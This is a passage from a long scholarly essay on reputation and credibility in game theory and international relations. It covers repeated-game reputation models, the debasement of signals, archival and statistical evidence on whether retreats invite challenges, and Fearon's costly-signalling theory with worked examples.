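| 10% | 1.46 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 1.06 | 1.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.83 |

The less patient firm gains from a 10 percent doubt but does not benefit from a guarantee of 0.77, because it can get 1 without a reputation. The pattern is the same with noise, though the figures differ. As the probability falls, the firm needs more patience to profit from it, and eventually more than it has. A lucky run of good reviews can revive the reputation for a while, but this becomes increasingly unlikely.

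Once the doubt has gone, play approaches an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the firm's type. Under a technical condition, Cripps and his co-authors construct equilibria in which a patient firm does well for a long time, but play almost certainly settles into low effort and the standard product in every period.

Those late periods hardly affect the firm's payoff as calculated at the start, but Mailath and Samuelson give two reasons to care about them. An analyst often doesn't know how old a relationship is, and someone concerned with everyone's welfare should also care about the customers who arrive late. The first reason applies well to states, whose rivalries rarely have a clear first round.

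### Standing firm in Chicken

The theorem does not cover a reputation for always going straight in Chicken. Its last condition fails because going straight while the other driver swerves is an equilibrium of the stage game. As long as the other driver swerves, an ordinary driver wants to go straight, just as a committed one would.

Cripps and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their sequel. If the committed action is part of a stage-game equilibrium, both types can take it in every round while the opponent keeps playing the best reply. Driver A goes straight and B swerves, and because both types of A act the same way, B learns nothing about A's type however good the evidence is, so B's initial doubt can last forever.

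A's advantage need not last, because A swerving and B going straight is also an equilibrium, and the theorem does not determine which of the two equilibria the players will reach. Once the pattern of A going straight and B swerving is established, the advantage also does not depend on B's doubt about whether A is ordinary. B would keep swerving even after learning that A is ordinary, as long as B still expected A to go straight.

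The theorem can fail to apply to a threat that always works, for a similar reason. Mailath and Samuelson give a version of the chain-store game in which both sides choose at the same time. If the challenger stays out, the defender gets 5 whether or not it planned to fight. The defender has no reason to change its plan, so fighting and staying out form an equilibrium.

The theorem applies when keeping a commitment takes resources even while the commitment is working. Suppose a navy has promised to patrol a strait, and a rival who expects patrols will comply with the navy's rules. Each patrol is expensive, the rival sees only some of them, and the navy is tempted to stay in port when the rival complies. The navy faces the same problem as the firm, with patrols in place of effort and compliance in place of the customised product. Many threats of punishment have this structure, because small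 violations continue even when deterrence mostly works, and punishing them keeps using up resources.

The same test applies to promises. The theorem does not apply to a reputation for always swerving either, because the other player's best reply is to go straight, and A then does best to swerve. A promise of restraint is more fragile if others' response to it makes breaking it profitable. A state that gains one mile of territory and promises to demand no more has this problem, because the victim's concession may make the next mile easier to take. A company that pledges to hold back a profitable product has it too, if outsiders cannot fully check what the company does.

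A can also have a reputation for standing firm most of the time. Suppose B thinks A may be a type that goes straight in 90 percent of rounds, chosen at random. B should swerve against that type, but if B swerves, an ordinary A does better by going straight every time. The theorem applies even if B sees every move, because a single swerve no longer distinguishes the two types. B will eventually learn that A is not the 90 percent type, possibly because A has been firmer than that type would be. A can therefore lose a reputation in the model's sense without losing credibility.

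### What keeps a reputation alive

The simplest remedy is perfect monitoring, in which customers see effort directly. A single lapse then exposes the firm as ordinary, as a single retreat exposes the incumbent in the chain-store model. That risk can keep an ordinary firm working hard in every period, so customers never learn its type.

Another remedy is to let a player's type change. Cripps and his co-authors concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something to renew the uncertainty about type, such as a small chance in each period that a different kind of player has taken over. A regular customer who has a bad meal at a restaurant may then suspect that there is a new cook instead of revising a long-held opinion of the old one.

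*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) studies a government that promises low taxes but may be an opportunist that would rather confiscate everything people produce. People see what the government does, but not when one type replaces the other. If types never changed, a patient opportunist would behave well forever. Phelan finds that even a tiny chance of replacement rules this out in equilibria where behaviour depends only on the government's current reputation. If opportunists always behaved well, a betrayal would not change how people expected the government to behave next, so an opportunist would do better to betray. If opportunists always betrayed, a single period of good behaviour would earn such a valuable reputation that an opportunist would prefer to behave well. After a betrayal, an opportunist therefore behaves well only some of the time, and trust returns gradually.

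Mailath and Samuelson adapt this model to the firm. In the table, the firm has a 5 percent chance of being replaced each period, and half of the newcomers are committed to high effort.

| Good periods since the last lapse | Probability that the firm is committed | Chance of a lapse now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 7% | 50% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 34% |
| 5 or more | 97.5% | 2.5% |

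Replacement thus makes a good reputation less secure when everyone can see what the player does, but it also makes a lost one recoverable. When the evidence is noisy, replacement can preserve reputations. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (2012), Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson show that the long-lived player is guaranteed a minimum payoff after any history. If a replacement occurs in 1 percent of periods and a tenth of newcomers are committed, the probability of facing a committed player can never fall below 0.1 percent. A player who is patient enough can always rebuild from there. The result requires replacement to be rare, but not too rare relative to the player's patience.

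These models assume that nobody sees the replacement happen. A change in which faction influences the president might go unseen, but an election does not. After an election, a rival has an obvious reason to estimate the new leader's type from scratch, which removes the benefit of a good record along with the damage from a bad one.

Short memories also help a firm rebuild its reputation. In Mailath and Samuelson's simplified version of a model by Liu, each customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. An ordinary firm slacks whenever its last action was good, then works hard half the time until it has restored its customers' trust. It can repeat this forever because no customer sees enough of the record to count the lapses.

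Even observers with a complete record may interpret it too simply. Mailath and Samuelson also describe a model by Jehiel and Samuelson in which customers assume that each firm works hard at some fixed rate, and estimate that rate from its past. A patient ordinary firm first raises its average enough to be trusted, if it needs to, and then slacks as often as it can without losing that trust. A government could similarly manipulate anyone who judges it by the percentage of its threats it has carried out.

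*The Reputation Trap* (Levine, 2021) examines equilibria in which a player with a good reputation is honest and keeps that reputation, while a player with a bad one can remain stuck with it because of something that happened long ago.

### Signals that lose value through use

A threat can also lose credibility because of what other players do. If many governments bluff with the same warning, it becomes less convincing even from a government that has never backed down.

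The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) that helps explain this. According to *Robert Jervis illuminating the dilemmas of international politics*, a survey of his work, Jervis separated signals of an actor's intentions that are easy to send from "indices", which are too burdensome or too much a part of the actor's nature to fake easily. An irresolute government can copy an easy signal, and each copy makes the signal less informative.

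Suppose that 20 percent of governments are resolute and always warn of "grave consequences" before they act. If only 5 percent of the others use the phrase, a listener who hears it can be 83 percent sure that the speaker is resolute. If 25 percent of them use it, the figure falls to 50 percent. If all of them do, it falls to 20 percent, the same as before the warning. A resolute government may still be unable to drop the phrase, because leaving it out could look like weakness, so it has to add something stronger.

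Debasement can stop before that point. Suppose opponents yield only if the speaker is at least 50 percent likely to be resolute. Once a quarter of the irresolute governments are bluffing, opponents have no clear reason to yield and will sometimes call the bluff. That risk deters further copying if a called bluff harms the bluffer. Otherwise, everyone may as well copy.

In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, the political scientist Robert Trager argues that even an ordinary diplomatic threat may cause a breach in relations that extends well beyond the issue in dispute. A state that cares little about the issue has less reason to take that risk, so a threat can convey information even though making it requires no resources. This is a good reason to doubt that all diplomatic language must become worthless, but the argument is weaker for states whose relations are already so bad that there is little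 left to damage.

Animals provide a parallel. Many species have several threat displays that all seem to mean that an attack may follow, and in 1980 the zoologist Malte Andersson proposed debasement as an explanation. In Andersson's account, a display begins as a movement that an animal makes when preparing to attack. Opponents avoid injury by retreating when they see it, so animals that don't intend to attack can benefit from making it too. As bluffing spreads, opponents pay less attention to the movement and more to some other sign of attack, which bluffers then copy. In Jervis's terms, an index gradually becomes a signal that is easy to fake.

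The number of displays alone does not prove this. Moynihan argued in *Types of Hostile Display* (1955) that a threatening bird has strong urges both to attack and to flee, and that a species' threat displays can differ somewhat in motivation. If each display reflects a different balance between the two urges, a species could use several without any having lost its value.

Bluffing does not have to spread without limit, either. Early theorists expected weak animals to exaggerate any threat that worked, but later models showed that threats can remain honest when bluffing has the right drawbacks and constraints. In a model the biologist Szabolcs Számadó published in 2008, the constraint is distance. An animal has to come close to its opponent to make a convincing threat, and at that range a bluffer is easy to attack.

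## The case that past retreats hardly matter, and the record of disputes between states

Models of reputation, including those in which it erodes slowly, assume that rivals use each other's past conduct to predict what they will do next. Several political scientists have searched government archives for evidence of this and found little. They argue that leaders judge a threat by the sender's stakes and capabilities at the time. If so, a state that retreats loses little beyond whatever was in dispute.

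### How leaders judged their rivals

In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found "massive evidence" that statesmen think others infer their resolve from their past conduct, but little evidence that statesmen draw such inferences about their opponents (cited in Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, 2018). American officials worried about their country's reputation in this way during the Vietnam War. A 1965 Defense Department memo attributed 70 percent of the case for staying to America's reputation, and only 30 percent to the direct benefits of keeping South Vietnam from falling to communism (cited in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, *What American Credibility Myth?*, 2016).

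Ted Hopf tested that worry from the Soviet side in *Peripheral Visions* (1994), which covers American policy in the Third World from 1965 to 1990. He found that Soviet leaders inferred nothing from American conduct there about how the United States would behave in Europe or East Asia. Schelling's case for defending distant places depends on their making that inference. John Orme (1992), however, argued that Soviet leaders did, in several cases, take a weak American response as a sign of low resolve.

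Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offers a psychological explanation in which people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they welcome to circumstances. Adversaries welcome a state's retreat, so they attribute it to a bad military position or trouble at home and don't expect it to happen again. They dislike its firmness, so they attribute that to character. Allies have the opposite wishes, so a state may look irresolute to them without looking irresolute to its adversaries. In Mercer's theory, unlike the chain-store models, a state can hardly lose a reputation for resolve among its adversaries by retreating, though it can gain one by standing firm.

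Mercer's cases include the Korean War. *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes a passage in which Mercer says that when North Korea attacked the South in 1950, the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, was certain that his country's credibility was at stake. According to Mercer's findings, quoted in The American Conservative, the French feared that American resolve would lead to a major war over territory of little strategic value, and didn't have the doubts about that resolve that Acheson was trying to dispel.

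Mercer's theory has a gap, though, because circumstances can last. If a government backed down because its parliament opposed a war, and the same parliament is still sitting, even a rival who attributes the retreat entirely to circumstances should expect another.

Daryl Press doubts that leaders consider past conduct at all when they judge a threat. Press's "current calculus" theory holds that they ask whether the sender has the power to carry out the threat and an interest in doing so. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), Press applies this theory to the crises of the 1930s, in which Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany. If retreats destroyed credibility, that record should have led German leaders to dismiss British and French threats. Press finds that they believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards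 Germany.

The Berlin crises are a harder test for the view that bluffing damages a state's credibility. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded negotiations to turn West Berlin into a "free city" and threatened to give East Germany control of access to the city if there was no agreement within six months. He let the deadline pass without carrying out the threat, then set another in 1961 and dropped that too. In *What causes credibility?* (2001), based on American and British archives, Press concludes that these unfulfilled threats did not damage Soviet credibility, which grew between 1958 and 1962. Western officials did not use the earlier retreats to judge it, even though they worried constantly about their own reputations.

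The Berlin evidence is strong against the idea that every bluff makes the next threat worthless. It is weaker against the idea that each bluff slightly reduces credibility, because other things were changing. A state whose military position is improving can become more credible overall even if its bluffs slow the gain. The retreats were also less clear-cut than they look in summary. George and Smoke (1974) point out that the 1958 note seemed to imply in one place that the deadline applied only to the start of negotiations, and Khrushchev said so privately two days later. Talks began in May 1959, so a Western official could reasonably have thought that Khrushchev had got part of what he asked for.

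Katagiri and Min (2018) later examined more than 18,000 declassified documents from the same crisis. They found that Soviet material actions shaped the White House's perceptions more than anything Soviet officials said, in public or in private. This fits Press's view that officials watch what the other side is doing now. But Katagiri and Min compared different kinds of current signals, so they did not measure how much an old bluff counted.

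### Where a reputation could escape notice

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, think the sceptics looked for the wrong evidence at the wrong time. In formal models, a retreat matters because it changes what others believe about a state's interests. Giving way suggests that the state cares little about the issue or expects to lose a great deal by fighting. Once a rival has drawn that conclusion, its ministers may say that the other side has little at stake without mentioning the retreat that led them to think so. A researcher who treats interests and reputation as competing explanations will then attribute to interests an effect that began with past conduct. Press accepts that using an adversary's history to assess its interests would count as evidence for reputation, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press gives this possibility too little attention.

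Their example is the Argentine invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had dealt with colonial problems by negotiation since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, where he thought it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects. Before the invasion, the junta therefore concluded that Britain would not fight for the islands. Once the crisis had begun, Argentine representatives kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but they did not cite Suez or Rhodesia. Anyone who read only the records from the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force would find no direct sign that reputation mattered.

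An example with invented figures shows why the timing matters so much. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government cares enough about some islands to fight for them. The government then retreats in a similar colonial dispute, as would 20 percent of governments that care that much and 80 percent of those that don't. The rival's estimate falls to 20 percent, and it invades. The government now sends a fleet, as would 95 percent of governments that care and only 5 percent of the others. The estimate rises to 83 percent, whereas without the earlier retreat it would have been 95 percent. The retreat therefore lowered the estimate by 30 percentage points before the crisis and by 12 during it, but by then it had already helped to cause the crisis.

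The political scientist James Fearon had already made a similar argument in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994). States decide whether to start a crisis partly on the basis of what they can already observe about the other side, so the crises that occur are not a random sample of possible confrontations. A defender with a record of standing firm will mostly face unusually determined challengers, because less determined states will have chosen not to challenge it.

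A comparison of crisis outcomes can therefore hide a reputation's effect even when that effect is large. Imagine 100 potential challengers facing a defender who has always stood firm and 100 facing a defender who has often retreated. Ten challenge the firm defender, and because they are the most determined, the defender prevails against only three. Forty challenge the other defender, many of them half-heartedly, and 12 give up when they meet resistance. Each defender prevails in 30 percent of its crises. A researcher who had data only on crises would conclude that a defender's record makes no difference, although the firm defender faced 30 fewer crises because of it.

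The same reasoning applies to military power and to any interests that are visible in advance, so it is not an ad hoc defense of reputation. It also means that the best place to look for harm from a retreat is in *general deterrence* (whether rivals start a dispute at all) rather than *immediate deterrence* (whether they back off once one is under way).

### Do more challenges follow a retreat?

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied 2,332 militarised disputes between states from 1816 to 2001, including threats to use force, displays of force, border violations and actual fighting. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute against the other, and which one. This matters because a state that has just retreated may start disputes to restore its reputation. A count of all its disputes would mix those it started with those its rivals started.

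They counted a state as having backed down if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and as having shown resolve if it used force and won. They left out ambiguous endings, such as that of the Yom Kippur War of 1973, which Egypt lost on the battlefield but in which it showed considerable resolve by taking on a stronger opponent. A state's score for backing down is 1 in the year after the retreat and falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches zero after a decade. They assumed this decline because theory suggests that old evidence matters less over time, and they also tried other rates. Because the decline is an assumption, their results don't estimate how long the damage lasts.

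The analysis controls for both states' military and economic capabilities, their level of democracy, whether they were neighbours or allies, whether either was a major power, and the timing of earlier conflict between them. The most important control is the number of disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years. A state that is often in disputes has more chances to retreat and is also more likely to be challenged again, even if other states ignore its retreats.

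| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Backed down last year, compared with not in ten years | more than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, controlling for the number of recent disputes | more than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent to whom the state had yielded | about 60% higher |
| Backed down over territory last year: new challenges over territory | more than 15 times as high |
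| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

The doubling in the second row also held with a different data set of crises, with a measure based on the share of recent disputes in which a state yielded, and when each pair of states was compared only with itself in other years. It is slightly larger than the difference in risk between a pair of states that includes a full autocracy and a pair of full democracies, but smaller than the effect of many measures of power. Most pairs of states have no dispute in most years, so even a doubled risk from any one rival is usually small.

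Yielding over an issue other than territory had a far smaller effect on later territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and that smaller effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.067). Disputes about who should govern a country followed much the same pattern as territorial ones, but disputes about policy didn't. A change of leader after the retreat made no detectable difference to how many new challenges a state attracted.

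Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016), objects that this evidence does not measure reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo define reputation as what others believe about a state's willingness to risk war, but they record how its previous disputes ended. In her view, they have shown only that states that are good at winning disputes have fewer of them.

The objection has some force, because a government that is weakening faster than the capability figures show may yield more often and attract more challengers even if nobody has learned from its retreats. The very large territorial figure may also have another explanation, since a state with an unsettled border is likely to retreat over it in one year and face a new claim in another. The 60 percent increase among states that weren't party to the original retreat is harder to explain in these ways, and is probably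 the best single piece of evidence that outsiders take notice.

Pfundstein Chamberlain's own evidence has a different weakness. She finds that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always carried out the compellent threats it made in crises, but that since the end of the Cold War those threats have failed more often than not. This is good evidence that carrying out threats doesn't guarantee compliance. But because the United States never backed down in these cases, they can't show what harm a retreat would have done. Easily frightened governments may also be missing from the record because they complied before any crisis developed.

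### Other counts of the same history

Earlier statistical work offered some support to both sides. *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth 1988) examined 58 cases in which a state tried to protect an ally or client from attack. Deterrence was more likely to fail if the defender had either backed down or been intransigent in a previous confrontation with the same attacker. It worked best when the defender answered the attacker's moves in kind. A simple theory of resolve predicts that backing down weakens later deterrence, but it does not easily explain why intransigence would too. Perhaps a rival humiliated by an intransigent defender comes back with a grievance, or wants to recover its own reputation.

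The sample is also disputed. Fearon (2002) recounts in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that Huth and Bruce Russett classed 34 of the 58 cases as successes, while Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein considered only ten of the cases properly classified. Fearon also objected that Huth's studies grouped defenders who had handled an earlier clash well with those who had never faced the attacker before, which could make past conduct look more important than it was. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed deterrence with a model in which each side anticipates the other. Many of their findings contradict Huth's, and many factors raised the chance of success over part of their range and lowered it over another.

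Vesna Danilovic's results are closer to those of the sceptics. *The sources of threat credibility in extended deterrence* (2001), which covers major powers from 1895 to 1985, found that a defender's interests in the disputed region strongly affected both whether a crisis arose and how it ended. In a book the following year, Danilovic found that interests predicted successful deterrence better than reputation did. That ranking is probably right, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo don't claim otherwise. But Danilovic measures interests from a state's observable ties to a region, and a rival may still use past conduct to estimate how much the state values those ties.

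Past retreats have also been studied in economic disputes, where less is at stake. According to PoliSciData's summary, a study of American threats to impose sanctions between 1971 and 2000 found that later targets were significantly less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down from such a threat. Unlike Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's test, this study examines whether a threat succeeds once it has been made, and the sceptics expect past retreats to have no effect at that stage.

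In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori focuses on honesty rather than resolve. She argues that diplomatic statements can be informative because governments want others to believe them in future. A government that threatens war and then gives way has exposed its own bluff, so others are less likely to believe its next statement. A government that admits from the outset that an issue isn't worth a war, and concedes it, has told the truth and may find it easier to convince others when it later says that something does matter.

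Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count both governments as having backed down if they yield without using force. If Sartori is right, their average combines cases in which a retreat revealed a bluff with cases in which it revealed nothing dishonest. A record of honesty could also make a government's promises more believable, while a record of fighting would not. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo mention research that finds separate evidence of reputations for honesty, for loyalty to allies and for repaying debts.

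### Leaders or countries

A president's retreat can burden later presidents if the resulting reputation attaches to the country rather than only to the leader. Renshon and colleagues ran two survey experiments to test whether reputations attach to leaders or countries. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 people in the United States to read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. Some read that A had stood firm in its earlier disputes with B, and others that it had backed down. The researchers also varied whether A still had the same leader, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger.

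Respondents put the chance that A would stand firm at 80 percent if it had stood firm before and 35 percent if it had backed down. The gap was about as large whichever country was stronger. When the earlier disputes had taken place under a different leader, the gap was still 35 percentage points. With the same leader in charge, it was 16 points wider if that leader had very little influence over foreign policy and 24 points wider if the leader had complete control.

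A second experiment, in early 2015, used a detailed hypothetical confrontation between the United States and Iran. In the scenario, nuclear talks had collapsed, a bomb set off by Iranian-backed terrorists had killed American tourists and nuclear scientists, and the United States had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. The extra detail gave respondents much else to judge by, but past conduct still moved their estimate of the chance that Iran would stand firm from 32 to 66 percent. Having the same leader added 5 points when the leader's influence was low and 11 when it was high.

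The researchers assigned Iran's past conduct at random, so hidden weakness can't explain the result, though it might explain the pattern in the historical data. The experiments are less decisive against Mercer, because respondents read either that a country had stood firm or that it had backed down, and nobody read about a country with no record. Mercer accepts that an adversary's firmness earns it a reputation, so firmness could account for much of the gap in the Iranian case. The respondents were also members of the public judging a page of text, and a wrong guess had no consequences for them.

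Danielle Lupton makes a stronger case that reputation matters for leaders. *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), which draws on archives and survey experiments, argues that new leaders acquire reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. Their early statements create expectations, and it does them serious harm if they fail to act as resolutely as they led others to expect. One chapter, *A Reputation for Resolute Action*, examines Berlin from the Soviet side. Eisenhower's early statements influenced Khrushchev's view of his resolve, but at the 1955 Geneva summit Khrushchev thought Dulles controlled the negotiations, so Eisenhower could not use the meeting to confirm his own reputation.

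In the crisis where Press found Western officials ignoring the Soviet record, Lupton finds a Soviet leader forming a view of an American president over several years. The two findings are compatible because they concern different observers, but they suggest that generalising from one side's archives is risky.

Lupton's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, who found that a country's reputation for backing down persisted under a new leader. A challenger may learn something about the country from a retreat and something more about the leader, as respondents did in the experiments, and historical data may be too coarse to detect the smaller of the two effects. Renshon and colleagues also cite evidence that rivals are more likely to test new leaders, which would offset some of the benefit of a change in leader.

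### Firmness after a retreat

A rival may be right to see a retreat as weakness but still be wrong to expect another retreat. In May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*. President Gerald Ford's administration responded with force, partly to show that the United States was still resolute after Vietnam.

Clare and Danilovic (2010), in *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts*, looked for this pattern in rivalries from 1816 to 1999. They found that states that had failed in past disputes and faced several rivals were more likely to start new disputes and to escalate them. They argue that having several rivals matters because it gives a display of resolve a larger audience. Such a display would be pointless in the chain-store models, but not if observers think that even resolute governments sometimes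 back down.

Together with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results, this finding implies that a retreat is more dangerous than either suggests alone. Rivals become more willing to challenge the state that retreated, and that state becomes more willing to fight. In Chicken, one driver goes straight because the other swerved last time, while the other has resolved never to swerve again. A careful rival would treat the other state's recent humiliation as a warning, but we can't tell from statistics on who starts disputes how many governments are that careful.

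Fighting to repair a reputation may not work either. Joshua Schwartz argues in *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022) that a war can leave a country weary and less willing to fight again, and that foreign governments notice. The evidence includes experiments on the British public and members of Parliament, party manifestos, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq war. Backing down still harms a reputation, other things being equal, but a state that fights to avoid that harm may look less resolute afterward than it did before.

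### Ukraine, Taiwan and Afghanistan

A retreat in one part of the world encourages a challenge in another only after several steps, which Myrick and Wang (2026) separate in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*. The potential challenger must think less of the defender's resolve, must expect the same weakness in a different crisis, and must change its own preferences as a result. Myrick and Wang ran an experiment in China in March 2022, just after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which they varied how they described the American response. People who read that the response was weak thought the United States less resolute, but their attitudes towards Taiwan didn't change.

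*Russian invasion of Ukraine and Chinese public support for war* describes experiments in China in June 2022 and June 2023 that produced a somewhat different result. Reminders of the invasion modestly increased support for using force, including against Taiwan, and information about Western military aid to Ukraine curbed the increase. The two studies may not be measuring the same thing, because respondents in this one learned about weapons the West had actually sent, which are evidence of its capabilities as well as its resolve. Neither study sampled the officials who would decide on an attack.

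The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 produced a clearer change in opinion. Rachel Myrick and William Marble, whose January 2026 article appears in Lewis (2026), in *Credible Threats*, compared surveys of more than 17,000 people in 24 countries before and after the fall of Kabul, and found that views of American leadership worsened substantially. But people can think a withdrawal was badly handled without expecting the United States to abandon its next ally. Mercer's distinction between friends and enemies also suggests that there would be more disappointment in allied countries than contempt in hostile ones.

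### What remains in dispute

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their works suggest. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review article, describes recent books as an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo don't defend Schelling's strongest claims about interdependence, and Pfundstein Chamberlain agrees that nobody would take American demands seriously if the United States never followed through on anything.

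They still disagree about how a retreat affects the next threat once a crisis has begun. Press's evidence comes from judgements made during crises, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's comes from the years before them, so both could be right. If both are, a retreat would affect how often a state has to play Chicken much more than how each game turns out. The sanctions study suggests that a retreat also affects outcomes, at least when nobody is risking a war.

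They also disagree about which kind of resolve observers judge, and both sides cite Saddam Hussein as evidence. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that he pointed to the American departure from Lebanon after the 1983 bombing of the Marines. The withdrawal from Somalia and the avoidance of casualties in Kosovo reinforced his belief that the United States would not accept heavy losses to overthrow him. Pfundstein Chamberlain replies that Saddam fully expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. Both accounts could be true if he believed the threat of war but doubted that the Americans would see the war through. Pfundstein Chamberlain therefore distinguishes willingness to start a war from willingness to bear its losses or inflict great violence. The United States carried out its threat in Kosovo and won, but Saddam still saw its caution about casualties as a weakness.

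Scholars also disagree about how much a state should sacrifice for its reputation. Schelling thought the 30,000 American deaths in Korea were "undoubtedly worth it" because of what Soviet leaders learned to expect from the war. Press concludes that countries shouldn't fight for credibility at all. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think that a reputation is worth something, especially to a state with commitments on several continents that can't concentrate its forces everywhere at once. But they wrote in 2016 that the United States had no adversary comparable to the Soviet Union, and in those conditions they would not accept losses on the scale of Korea to protect its reputation.

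## The case that the cost of the signal is what counts

Even a rival who ignores a government's past can learn from what it does in the present crisis, if an irresolute government would not do the same. Fearon set out the standard theory in two articles. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), two leaders confront each other in public, and at any point either can escalate, start a war or give way. A leader who gives way suffers an audience cost, a penalty from people watching at home or abroad, and this cost grows the longer the confrontation lasts.

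Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it does something that costs nothing now but makes backing down later costly, such as staking its reputation on a public threat.

### When a bluffer will copy a signal

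An example shows how the two signals differ. Its payoffs are those in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026), multiplied by ten. A defender holds territory worth 30 to a resolute defender and 8 to an irresolute one. Either type would win a war 60 percent of the time, and the war would cost it 15. Fighting brings a resolute defender 3 on average (0.6 × 30 − 15) and an irresolute one −10.2. Giving up the territory brings 0, so only the resolute defender fights.

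Challengers value the territory at anything from 0 to 15, with every value equally likely, and a war lowers their payoff by 4. A challenger that is certain the defender will fight attacks only if it values the territory at more than 10. A defender known to be resolute therefore deters two thirds of challengers, while one known to be irresolute deters none.

Suppose resolute defenders mobilise at a cost of *s*, and challengers assume that anyone who mobilises is resolute. An irresolute defender who also mobilises keeps the territory two thirds of the time, for an expected payoff of ⅔ × 8 − *s*. It gets 0 if it doesn't mobilise, so it gains nothing by copying once *s* reaches 5.33. More generally, if a resolute defender deters a share *d* of challengers and a bluffer values the prize at *V*, the signal must cost at least *dV* to remove the gain from bluffing.

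A defender that bluffs with a public threat incurs the audience cost *s* only if a challenger attacks anyway. The bluff's expected payoff is *dV* − (1 − *d*)*s*, so deterring bluffs requires *s* to be at least *dV*/(1 − *d*), or 16 in the example. That is three times the cost of the mobilisation, but a resolute defender never incurs it because it fights when attacked. A resolute defender's average payoff is 21 with the threat and 15.7 with the mobilisation.

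In Fearon's 1997 model, no government bluffs with either kind of signal. Real signals often combine the two. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning, which makes the government more willing to fight. When a signal does both, some bluffing can occur.

### Why tied hands can bring more war

The audience cost in the example does not need to reach 16 to stop bluffing. Once it exceeds 10.2, an irresolute defender who has made a threat would rather fight than back down. Making the threat and carrying it out if challenged gives that defender an expected payoff of ⅔ × 8 − ⅓ × 10.2, or about 1.9, which is better than 0. Irresolute defenders therefore make the threat too, and a challenger who isn't deterred meets resistance every time. Mobilisation does not have this effect, because the money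 is spent whether or not the defender fights.

The table assumes that half of all defenders are resolute.

| Signal | What an irresolute defender does | Chance of war | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation costing 5.33 | stays quiet and yields | 17% | 7.8 |
| Threat with an audience cost of 6 | bluffs 22% of the time, yields if attacked | 29% | 7.3 |
| Threat with an audience cost above 10.2 | makes the threat and fights | 33% | 11.5 |

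A small audience cost also raises the risk of war, but for a different reason. An audience cost of 6 is too low to stop all bluffing, so a threat deters only 43 percent of challengers instead of 67 percent. Some of the others attack, hoping to expose a bluff, and face a defender who is willing to fight.

Tying hands therefore leaves less room for bluffing than sinking costs only in that a large enough audience cost makes the bluffer willing to fight. Fearon found that tying hands leaves the defender better off on average but carries a greater risk of war. The extra risk disappears if few challengers can be deterred. For example, if a resolute defender deterred only 40 percent of them, an audience cost of 5.33 would stop bluffing without making irresolute defenders fight.

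### What changes from one crisis to the next

*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) notes that Fearon's 1994 model has no future interaction, so applying it to repeated crises requires a further inference. Neither of the two thresholds depends on how often a government has used the signal, so a mobilisation that would cost a bluffer 5.33 should be as convincing the tenth time as the first.

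The signal stops being convincing if it becomes cheap. If an army turns its show of force into routine training that it would have paid for anyway, irresolute governments can afford to copy it. The signal can also fail because the stakes have risen. If an irresolute defender valued the territory at 16 instead of 8, the mobilisation would have to cost 10.7 to be convincing. A gesture that was enough in a minor dispute may therefore be too small in a major one, even though nobody has lost credibility in between.

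Audience costs are harder for a rival to judge, because leaders incur them only if they retreat. If rivals think a country's public is equally likely to punish retreats or to ignore them, and that a punishing public still ignores one retreat in ten, then a leader who retreats unpunished lowers their estimate that the public is the punishing kind from 50 to 9 percent. Rivals will see that leader's next threat as less binding, and perhaps a successor's too, since the successor faces the same public.

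If a retreat ends the leader's career, rivals learn that the public punishes retreats, and the successor's threats should become more believable. In the chain-store models, by contrast, every retreat destroys the defender's reputation. A long run of successful threats doesn't show whether the public would punish a retreat, because the leader never retreats.

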